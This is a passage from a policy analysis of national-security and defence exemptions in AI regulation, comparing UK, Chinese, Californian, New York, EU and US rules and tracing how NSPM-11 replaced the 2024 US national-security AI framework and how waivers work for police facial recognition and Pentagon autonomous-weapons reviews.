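The United Kingdom has no general AI act. The nearest equivalent is data protection law, which applies when an AI system processes information about identifiable people. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, an organisation may set aside many of the usual rules where national security or defence requires it. For instance, it might refuse to tell a suspect what data it holds, but it would still need a lawful basis for holding the data.

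The organisation first decides for itself whether the exemption is necessary. If someone challenges that decision, a minister can sign a national security certificate, which the 2018 Act treats as "conclusive evidence" that the exemption is necessary. Certificates are available for national security but not for defence. Anyone directly affected by a certificate can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash the certificate if the minister had no reasonable grounds for signing it.

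This system defers heavily to ministers, but it leaves more to inspect than the EU's exclusion does. A certificate has a signature, a date and a description of the data, whereas a European government can treat an AI system as outside the AI Act without producing any document. However, an organisation can rely on the exemption without asking for a certificate, and a person who does not know about the surveillance cannot appeal.

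The UK is also unusual in allowing joint work by police and an intelligence service to follow the intelligence services' own data rules, which are lighter than the ordinary police rules. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a minister can place such work under those rules. In the EU, by contrast, adding a police purpose to an intelligence system brings it under the AI Act.

### China, California and New York

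China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover generative AI services offered "to the public" in mainland China. Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public fall outside the measures, so a separate exclusion for defence is unnecessary. The measures therefore don't apply to a model that the army runs internally, or to one that a bank runs for its own staff. If a company offers the same model to the public, that service is still covered. National security appears in the measures as a restriction on providers, which must not generate content that endangers it.

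California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the developers of the most advanced models. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law has no general exclusion for defence, and a developer keeps its duties when it sells a model to the military. But several provisions make room for the federal government:

- The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer must consider whether its model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but not what a federal agency might lawfully do with the model.
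- The law gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.
- Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect national security. They must explain the redaction as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

The contract provision could matter most, because it lets a federal buyer and a company agree on terms that override the state's rules. The word "strictly" limits this to cases where the company cannot obey both the contract and the state's rules.

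New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, applies to a similar group of developers from January 2027. Legislators later amended it to follow California's law more closely. Like that law, it has no general exclusion for defence and lets developers redact what they publish. Neither state could do much more about military uses, because American states have little power to regulate federal agencies.

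### Which wording protects most

| Law and status | What is excluded | Who decides | Mixed uses | What duty remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, national security (not in force) | Activities related to national security, if the state chooses | The state | Covered for other purposes | Comply with international law and respect democratic institutions |
| Council of Europe convention, defence (not in force) | All defence matters | The state | Not addressed | None in the convention |
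| South Korea (in force) | AI solely for defence or national security | The government, by decree | Probably covered, but translations differ | None in the Act |
| Brazil (bill, Senate version) | AI solely for national defence | Nobody named | Covered | None in the bill |
| Vietnam (in force) | AI only for defence, security or cryptography | Nobody named | Covered | None in the AI law |
| United Kingdom (in force) | Particular data rules, where security or defence requires it | The organisation, then a minister | Joint police and intelligence work can move to lighter rules | A lawful basis for using the data |
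| China (in force) | AI not offered to the public | Depends on whether the service is public | The public service is covered | None in the measures |
| California (in force) and New York (from January 2027) | No general defence exclusion | Developers decide what to redact | Covered | The developer's duties for the model |

Brazil's approach of exempting only defence would probably protect the most people, because intelligence and police work affects far more of a country's own residents than weapons do. California's approach of placing duties on the developer also helps, because the safety work happens before any government buys the model, but it does little to limit how the buyer then uses it.

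When a law excludes national security, the most useful limit is a test that exempts each use only if national security is its sole purpose, as in the EU. A published list of tasks like Korea's would strengthen this test. So would a signed certificate like the UK's, if the law made it compulsory and let a tribunal examine the evidence afresh. No country in the table combines all of these.

The convention's defence clause leaves the least protection because it has no exclusivity test and sets no conditions. Vietnam's broad reference to security may be worse for ordinary people in practice, since it could cover much of what the police do. The UK's rule on joint work carries a similar risk, although a minister must approve each arrangement.

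## How the United States replaced law with internal rules for security agencies

The United States has one set of rules for civilian agencies' own use of AI and another for national security systems, rather than a general AI law that excludes defence. Presidents write the national security rules, and in June 2026 President Trump replaced his predecessor's version with a much shorter one.

### Why security systems have separate rules

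The civilian rules have some backing from Congress. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue its memorandum, and agencies must publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to list their AI uses, but OMB also cites it as grounds for letting the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies leave their uses out of the public AI strategies that other large agencies write. Presidents have set most of the rules for the uses these laws don't cover.

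Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, was published in the Federal Register (2023) on 1 November 2023. Section 4.8 directed White House officials to draft a separate memorandum on AI in national security systems and for military and intelligence purposes. The memorandum had to include risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of "United States persons", a legal term that covers permanent residents as well as citizens. In some contexts it also had to protect other foreigners.

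Biden signed the result, known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for a publicly available framework that would match OMB's civilian rules as closely as feasible. Every federal use of AI then formally fell under either OMB's rules or the framework.

### What the 2024 framework required

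The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) banned nine kinds of use. Agencies could not use AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised legal rights, such as joining a protest
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or a similar trait
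- infer someone's emotions without a lawful and justified reason
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- make the final decision on anyone's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without a warning to the reader
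- take humans out of actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

Some of these bans added little. Unlawfully suppressing speech, for example, is illegal whether or not an agency uses AI. The word "solely" also left a loophole, because an agency could track a protester if it had any other reason to. The bans on AI deciding immigration cases and on removing humans from nuclear decisions were firmer, because neither depended on what counts as lawful.

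A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue if they took precautions. It included identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and working with chemical, biological or nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons. It also covered malicious software that rewrites its own code or spreads without human oversight. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon directive.

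Suppose an intelligence agency wanted software that searches phone and travel records and flags possible terrorists. Before using it, the agency had to work through these steps:

1. Write an assessment of the software's purpose, benefits and risks, and show that it suits the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use it.
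2. Check where the training data came from and whether it was good enough. If the supplier would not share the data, the agency needed a description of it.
3. Test the software in realistic conditions and, as far as practicable, have someone who did not develop it carry out an evaluation.
4. Check whether it made more mistakes about some demographic groups than others.
5. Train the operators, including in how people come to trust a machine too much, and decide who was accountable for acting on a match.

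Once the software was running, the agency had to monitor it regularly and give staff a way to report problems. Each year, it also had to list the software in a nonpublic inventory of high-impact uses and send that inventory to the president's national security adviser.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for one system, for up to a year at a time. The officer had to consult civil liberties staff and conclude in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights, unacceptably hinder critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The department head and the national security adviser had to be told of the waiver within three days. Civilian agencies have 30 days to report a waiver to OMB, but they must also publish a summary of each one and the reason for it. Security departments had to publish only the total number of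 waivers each year.

Congress could learn more about waivers than the public could. Civil liberties officers had to include every waiver, with its justification and evidence, in the yearly reports they send to congressional committees and the agency's head under a 2007 law. The framework's main weakness was that it gave nobody outside the executive branch the power to block a waiver, and officials could renew one every year without limit.

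It is unclear how much the framework changed in practice. Agencies had until late April 2025 to start following its main practices, and by then Biden had left office. Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, his first day back in office, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed an order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), that directed his advisers to review all government actions taken under the revoked order, including NSM-25. When OMB issued new civilian rules in April 2025, it named three policies that still governed AI in national security systems, and the framework was not among them.

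### What NSPM-11 put in its place

NSM-25 nevertheless remained formally in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump signed NSPM-11. A single sentence in the new memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance clearly includes the framework. It may also include the more detailed rules that NSM-25 required each department to write, but the memorandum does not list what it cancels.

NSPM-11 sets out four pillars:

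- Adoption. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- Adaptation. Agencies should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
- Assurance. Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no supplier can switch it off or materially change it without the government's approval.
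- Accountability. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies.

The third pillar requires testing of all AI systems in the security agencies, while the framework's testing duty covers only high-impact ones. But the tests have a narrower purpose than the framework's, which is to establish that a system is secure, works reliably, stays available and can exchange data with other systems. For the software that flags possible terrorists, that means checking that it performs as required and that an enemy cannot tamper with it. The memorandum does not require anyone to check whether the software wrongly flags people of one ethnicity more often than others, although a good commander might want to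 know because false alarms waste analysts' time.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October 2026 to send standard testing methods to the White House, which may publish them "where appropriate". These methods will probably matter more than the pillar itself. "Reliability", for example, means performing as required under given conditions, and testers will have to decide how many false alarms a system may raise and still count as reliable.

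The memorandum relies mostly on existing law to protect civil liberties. It forbids surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful", which agencies were already barred from conducting. It also refers to the privacy of "American citizens", whereas Executive Order 14110 referred to United States persons. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that constitutional rights and privacy protections also cover noncitizens. A presidential memorandum cannot take those rights away, and this one requires agencies to follow the law, but in practice an agency might design its privacy checks with only citizens in mind.

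NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from failures, data leaks and attacks, but the term appears nowhere else in the unclassified text. The drafters may have cut a provision that used it, or the term may be meant for the classified annex, which was due by 3 September 2026.

Like NSPM-11, Biden's NSM-25 had a classified annex, but its main safeguards were public and the annex dealt with additional sensitive matters, such as countering adversaries' use of AI. The public part of NSPM-11 contains far fewer safeguards, so outsiders know less about what its annex might add or take away.

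### The policy that was due in September

The framework's detailed replacement was supposed to be a governance policy for AI in national security systems. NSPM-11 assigned the policy to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, a group of agencies that sets security rules for those systems, again with a deadline of 3 September. A week after signing NSPM-11, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which consolidates governance authority under the committee, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*.

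As of early December 2026, the policy does not appear to be public. The committee and OMB may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without publishing it. NSM-25 called for a public framework where feasible, but NSPM-11 has no such requirement for the new policy. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract terms, so suppliers could learn the policy's contents before anyone else.

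NSPM-11 requires the policy to include reporting requirements and to be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian systems, such as OMB's memorandum, "to the extent appropriate". Many of the old safeguards could return if the policy follows those rules closely. OMB requires testing, monitoring, human oversight, an independently reviewed impact assessment and a way for people to appeal. Its list of high-impact uses includes forecasting crime, scoring individuals for risk and recognizing faces in a crowd.

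Copying the civilian rules would still leave two gaps. OMB's memorandum has no list of banned uses, so copying it would not restore the nine bans. The memorandum also exempts the intelligence agencies from its minimum practices, and a policy that copied this exemption would leave out some of the agencies that most need those practices.

### Old and new rules side by side

The table compares the framework with the public text of NSPM-11. "Dropped" means neither NSPM-11 nor OMB's civilian rules contain an equivalent, so the missing policy is unlikely to restore the safeguard. "Not publicly known" means OMB's rules contain an equivalent, so the missing policy might restore the safeguard.

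| Safeguard | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Realistic tests of high-impact AI, and no use if it falls short | Security and performance tests for all AI | Kept |
| Operator training | Training on each system and its limits | A common curriculum on using AI and its limits | Kept |
| Protection of speech and protest | No tracking of people solely for exercising their rights | No censorship or unlawful surveillance | Weakened |
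| Civilian casualty estimates | Rigorous testing and trained oversight | Only the general testing and training duties | Weakened |
| Human oversight | Clear accountability for each AI-based decision, and senior approval for the riskiest uses | Commanders and agency heads are accountable | Weakened |
| Monitoring | Regular checks and periodic human reviews | Systems must be *capable* of being monitored and corrected | Weakened |
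| Inferring emotions, or traits from biometrics | Banned, with exceptions | No mention | Dropped |
| AI making final immigration decisions | Banned | No mention | Dropped |
| Human role in nuclear decisions | Required | No mention, though other nuclear policy may require it | Dropped |
| Warnings on intelligence reports based only on AI | Required | No mention | Dropped |
| Channels for staff to report harm | Required, with whistleblower protection | No mention, though general whistleblower law remains | Dropped |
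| Risk assessment and independent review | Required for high-impact AI | Left to the policy | Not publicly known |
| Checks for discrimination | Required for high-impact AI | Left to the policy | Not publicly known |
| Inventory of high-impact uses | Yearly, to the national security adviser | Left to the policy | Not publicly known |
| Waivers | One year, renewable, with a yearly public total | Left to the policy | Not publicly known |

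The safeguards marked "kept" mostly help a system perform its function, while the dropped ones mostly protect people outside the agency or let readers judge how far to trust what a machine produced.

### Two readings of the change

According to *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a White House fact sheet published with NSPM-11, the old memorandum, NSM-25, burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dangerously dependent on single suppliers. The first complaint has some basis in the text, since the framework required chief AI officers to promote "equity and inclusion" in AI governance. But the framework's check for uneven error rates was also an ordinary performance test. The second complaint does not fit the text well, since NSM-25 called for procurement rules that would keep the market competitive and give the government access to a wide range of AI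 systems. Agencies may still have ended up dependent on one supplier despite this policy.

Several specialists outside the administration also saw little cause for alarm. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, presented the memorandum as modernising defence and intelligence institutions. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change". His opinion carries some weight because he helped write the Biden-era policies and has no obvious reason to play down their loss. He pointed to the human chain of command, in which commanders are responsible for how their forces use AI. NSM-25 contained the same idea.

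Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, called the new standard "precise" and praised the decision to bring testing in-house. Nguyen said the old approach sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests. NSM-25 did use that body to check models for general dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, but it already left agencies to judge whether a model was fit for their own security work. Nguyen also counted independent evaluation among the new tools. The public text of NSPM-11 mentions a test range and standard methods, but it does not require the evaluators to be independent.

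Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, did not see "a dramatic break" either. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, he said NSPM-11 emphasised the right things about testing and control, but warned that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

EPIC saw the same document as a loss. It argued that the framework had given agencies concrete steps for protecting people's rights, whereas NSPM-11 contains little guidance on this and mostly pushes in the opposite direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also described a decisive shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption.

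The two sides disagree partly because they compared different things. Horowitz and Shanahan compared the aims of the two memorandums, which overlap, while EPIC compared the instructions, most of which have been removed. The instructions matter more to someone whom a machine might wrongly flag as a terrorist. An aim such as accountability helps an agency assign blame after a mistake, but the risk assessment and independent review were meant to catch the mistake first.

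Supporters can reply that accountable commanders will order such checks themselves, and choose better ones than those on a White House checklist. That is plausible for failures that would endanger the mission, but less convincing for harm to outsiders, who often never learn which system affected them and so cannot complain to the commander. Horowitz himself doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out the policy. EPIC's reading therefore fits the published rules better, although a strong governance policy would narrow the difference.

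### Why nobody can enforce these rules in court

NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its staff, under a closing clause that is standard in presidential orders. Biden's framework had the same clause in a footnote, and OMB's civilian rules create no rights for the public either.

The clause reflects the legal status of a presidential memorandum, which is an instruction from the president to executive branch staff, much like a company's staff handbook. To win in court, a person normally needs a right that comes from the Constitution, a statute or a regulation with the force of law. If an agency had skipped the bias check on its terrorist-flagging software in 2025 and a man had lost his job because of a false match, he could not have sued over the missing check. His lawyers would have had to discover that the software existed, then find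 another basis for a suit, such as a breach of his constitutional rights.

Internal rules can still change behaviour. Managers can discipline staff who ignore them, lawyers can delay a project, and the national security adviser can ask why an agency has so many waivers. But all these people work under the president, so the rules constrain officials much more than they constrain the White House.

There is a reasonable case for keeping such rules out of court. If every ban could lead to a lawsuit, White House lawyers would probably write fewer and vaguer ones, and the framework's specific limits might never have existed. Judges would also have to second-guess secret operations they knew little about. The drawback is that the rules do not last. NSM-25 was in force for just over 19 months, and ending it required only a signature, without a vote.

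Statutory safeguards are harder to remove. The framework relied partly on privacy and civil liberties officers, and those posts survived its repeal because an act of Congress requires them. Nguyen wants Congress to protect more of the rules this way by writing NSPM-11's testing and accountability measures, and its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, into the annual defence and intelligence bills. Copying the surveillance ban into statute would change nothing unless Congress also defined "unlawful", and Nguyen acknowledged that NSPM-11 leaves open who should define it. Horowitz also wanted Congress to stay involved, but noted growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets.

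## Waivers and approval after the fact

Some exceptions let an official waive or postpone a safeguard for one use while it stays in force for everyone else. The EU AI Act has several for the police, and the Pentagon has one for autonomous weapons. How much protection remains depends on who decides, how long the exception lasts, who is told about it and what happens if approval is refused.

### Live facial recognition in an urgent case

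Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which mostly means live facial recognition. Member states can allow it for three purposes, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as narrow:

- searching for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a foreseeable terrorist attack
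- finding a suspect in a serious crime that the Act lists, such as murder or armed robbery, if the maximum national sentence is at least four years

Police normally need advance permission from a judge or an independent authority whose decisions are binding. In an urgent case, they can start first but must ask within 24 hours. *Recital 35*, on the European Commission's website, limits urgent use to the "absolute minimum necessary" and says the police should explain why they could not ask earlier.

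Suppose a police force uses this route and a judge turns it down the next day:

| Time | What happens | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 16:00 | Police hear that a man wanted for armed robbery is heading for the main station | A national law must already allow the use, and the police must have assessed its effects on fundamental rights. Urgency excuses neither |
| Friday, 16:20 | They start matching travellers' faces without permission | They must keep the use to a minimum, but can enter the system in the EU's database later |
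| Friday, 19:00 | The system flags a traveller and officers stop him, but he is the wrong man | Officers may not take a decision with harmful legal effects for him on the match alone |
| Saturday, 11:00 | Police ask a judge for permission | They have until 16:20 at the latest, and must not delay without reason |
| Saturday, 15:00 | The judge refuses because the watch list also held 300 people with no link to the robbery | Police must switch the system off at once and delete the data and results |
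| Afterwards | Police report the use | The AI regulator and the data protection authority get a notice without sensitive operational data |

The refusal has consequences, but it comes after almost 23 hours. If 100,000 people pass through the station in that time, the system has compared all their faces with the list before any judge has seen the case. The system could have run for longer, because the Act sets no deadline for the judge and does not require the police to stop while they wait for a decision.

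According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*, deletion covers the images the system captured and the results it produced, but not material that police lawfully acquired under another law. The station's ordinary camera recordings could therefore survive, and detectives might later search them for the same man under looser rules. Deletion may even hurt the traveller whom officers stopped by mistake, since he would need the record of the false match to support a complaint. Under the Act, national law decides whether a court may use evidence that officers found during such a stop.

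The urgent route offers the most protection when a search lasts for days, as it might for a kidnapped child, because a judge can stop an unjustified use near its start. It offers much less protection at a demonstration, which usually ends within an afternoon.

### National laws and the Hungarian case

A country can use these exceptions only if it passes a law specifying which purposes and crimes qualify and how police ask for permission. Without such a law the ban is complete, and police cannot use the urgent route even for a kidnapping. In Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office stressed that member states cannot negotiate over how the Act applies, though they can adopt stricter rules.

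Governments must send laws that allow use of the exception to the European Commission within 30 days of adopting them. The Act requires the Commission to publish yearly figures on use but not a list of these laws, so finding out which countries have one may mean searching 27 sets of national statutes. Not every law on police cameras relies on the exception. France's video surveillance trial for the 2024 Olympics, for instance, did not need it because the trial excluded facial recognition.

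Hungary's 2025 rules, which let police use facial recognition against people at banned Pride events, would clearly breach Article 5 if the matching was live. Taking part in a banned assembly was a minor offence punished by a fine, not a listed crime with a four-year maximum sentence, and a peaceful march does not threaten anyone's life.

The government's best defence would be that officers compared stored images afterwards. Under the Act, a match still counts as "real-time" after a short delay, so police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes. A comparison made the following week would probably fall outside the ban and under the rules for later searches, which do not take effect until December 2027. Until then, people at a march would have to rely mainly on data protection and human rights law. The fine is the same whether the match takes a second or a week, so the difference hardly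 matters to someone deciding whether to attend.

### Later searches

Article 26(10) of the Act covers searches of recorded images for a person suspected or convicted of a crime. Police must ask a judge or an administrative authority for permission, either in advance or within 48 hours of starting. They don't have to show that the case was urgent, so searching before asking can become routine. A court must be able to review the administrative authority's decisions, but the authority doesn't have to be independent, although the Act requires that for live recognition.

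There is also a large exception. Police need no permission for the *initial* identification of a possible suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Two searches in one burglary case show the difference:

- A camera films an unknown man breaking into a pharmacy, and detectives run his face through a database to find his name. They need no permission.
- Detectives now know his name and want to trace him through a month of recordings from the station. They have 48 hours to ask.

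The first kind of search is the most likely to pick out an innocent person, because the police have no name yet and the software may offer them several lookalikes. Other rules protect people in that position. Officers may not take a decision with harmful legal effects based on the match alone, and they must record each search in the police file and show regulators the record on request. Police must also report their use of the software to regulators every year. Every search must be linked to something specific, such as an offence, a foreseeable threat of one or a missing person.

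If the authority refuses permission, police must stop the search and delete the personal data connected with it. A search may take only seconds, so a refusal will rarely prevent it, but a refusal can still keep the results out of the investigation if detectives have not already acted on them.

The campaign group EDRi reads the Act more strictly, arguing in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* that police cannot use later searches until their country has updated its laws to meet the Act's conditions. Article 5 requires a national law for live recognition, but Article 26(10), which covers later searches, only allows member states to add stricter rules. The EU's data protection directive for police supports EDRi's reading better because it generally requires a legal basis for processing biometric data, although some countries may already have one.

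### Using a system before its assessment is finished

Article 46, "Derogation from conformity assessment procedure", allows a country's market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, to permit temporary use of a high-risk system in exceptional cases before its conformity assessment is finished. The supplier must complete the assessment without undue delay.

A rescue service might want software to rank emergency calls after an earthquake. On the ordinary route, it gets permission only if the regulator concludes that the software meets the Act's substantive requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. The exception therefore waives the usual procedure, but these requirements still apply. The regulator then informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If one does, the Commission decides whether the permission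 was justified. The regulator must withdraw any permission the Commission finds unjustified.

Requesting early use can bring more outside scrutiny than the normal procedure. The maker of call-ranking software usually assesses its own product, with no outside body involved, but a supplier that asks for early use has to convince a regulator.

In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can also start using the system and request permission "during or after the use". They must ask without undue delay, but the Act sets no limit in hours. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results. That remedy is almost useless for the earthquake software, because discarding a bad ranking doesn't help someone whose ambulance has already come too late.

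The urgent route is easy to defend, since a rescue service with 5,000 unanswered calls may do more harm by waiting than by using imperfect software. It is less clear why its time limit should be vaguer than the one for facial recognition. A short request takes an hour to write, and the regulator could then at least warn the service about known faults while calls are still coming in.

### A register that the public cannot read

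Public authorities must enter their high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which is public. Article 49 puts systems for police, migration, asylum and border control in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can read. No official has to approve this restriction in each case, and it has no end date.

The closed entries also contain less information. A supplier leaves out any certificate from an outside assessor and the description of how its system works and what data it uses. A police force leaves out the summary of its fundamental rights assessment. These omissions are odd, because the readers are officials whose job is to supervise such systems. Closing the register already achieves the reasonable aim of hiding a system's weak points from criminals.

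Regulators can still request documents directly, but they have to know what to ask for, and they will hear from fewer journalists and lawyers who might point them to a problem.

### How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

The main American exception of this kind is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen.

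The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires a senior review on top of the usual tests and legal checks. Suppose the Navy wants drones that hunt enemy attack boats on their own, in waters where jamming cuts the radio link. The project needs approval twice:

1. Before formal development, from the Under Secretaries for policy and for research, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within a set time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that testing plans and a preliminary legal review exist.
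2. Before fielding, from the same officials, except that the Under Secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. They look at test results under realistic conditions, training, the final legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram the drones quickly if they misbehave.

A major change to the software, mission or targets requires a new review. Drones approved for the open sea might therefore need another review before they hunt for targets in a crowded harbour.

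Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

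The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that target equipment, and an operator must be able to step in. The exemptions make sense because a crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile and the target is rarely a person. The directive does not cover cyber tools, so an AI agent that attacks computer networks on its own needs no review under it.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the most open to dispute. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons could operate fully autonomously but the military runs them as semi-autonomous by policy alone. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, yet in practice an operator has made the final decision to attack. The article also gives the hypothetical case of a commander who sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks.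 If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether hunting them one by one still counts as attacking the group that the commander chose.

The directive partly deals with this problem by forbidding commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways its exemption doesn't cover without approval. It also calls for officials to document why a weapon is exempt. But those documents stay inside the Pentagon, and its spokespeople would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

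### What the waiver lifts

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver, so the Under Secretary for policy could ask to skip a review in which the Vice Chairman was likely to object. The directive does not define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a later review.

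The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the section that sets out how they work. Several safeguards remain:

- The weapon's design must still leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force.
- The armed service must still test the weapon realistically and train its operators.
- Lawyers must still review whether the weapon complies with the law of war.
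- Commanders must still follow the law of war when they use it.

With a waiver, the Navy would still have to test its drones, but no panel of senior officials would have to review the results before the drones went to sea. That would leave the Navy, which wants the drones, to judge whether the work was good enough. The human judgment requirement is also looser than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the requirement does not mean manual control of the weapon, and that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

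There is some reason to doubt that the remaining safeguards work reliably without a senior check. A congressional watchdog reported in October that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). That finding concerns AI guidelines in general and does not show that anyone has misused a waiver.

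The case for having a waiver is still fairly strong. An enemy may start jamming every radio-controlled drone in a war zone, and troops may then need autonomous ones within days. The case for waiving the first approval is weaker, because a project only entering formal development is probably months from the battlefield, so a few weeks of review would seldom decide a battle.

Officials also face growing pressure not to refuse requests. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a special task force. This gives officials a reason to approve requests, because refusals are recorded this way and approvals are not. Recording the risks of delay is still sensible, since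 drones have repeatedly flown over American bases. The order keeps legal reviews and does not waive the directive.

### Thirty days to tell Congress

Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver. Until then, the Pentagon had no specific duty to tell Congress about these waivers. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex.

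The duty to state a duration is useful because the directive sets no time limit on waivers. If a notice gives six months, the committees can ask in the seventh whether the weapon has gone through its review. But the law does not let them block a waiver, and the 30-day deadline for notifying them runs from the day it is signed. If the Deputy Secretary signs a waiver for the Navy's drones on 1 March, the drones could sink boats on 5 March, and the committees might not hear about the waiver until the end of the month.

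According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must tell the committees within 30 days about any change to the directive, and must report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 also added legal reviews to that yearly report.

Section 1061 also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by renumbering the document. A new directive could still make the section irrelevant by narrowing or abolishing the senior review, because there would be fewer waivers to report. The committees would learn of the change itself, but not necessarily of each weapon it allowed through.

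### The overdue revision

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in NSPM-11 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

Senator Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to question the speed of the rewrite (Gallego 2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that he wanted answers by 26 June. His argument is more likely to persuade the military than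 an appeal to civil liberties, because he presents the review as protection for American troops.

Revising the directive would not necessarily weaken it. Just Security wanted clearer definitions, including how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined, and an annual review could help the rules keep up with the technology. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further by writing the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by editing its own directive (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

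The military is organising to use far more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set October 2027 as the date for the new command to begin operating. The command will probably want quick approvals, and nobody outside the government knows yet what those will involve.

### Waivers in civilian agencies

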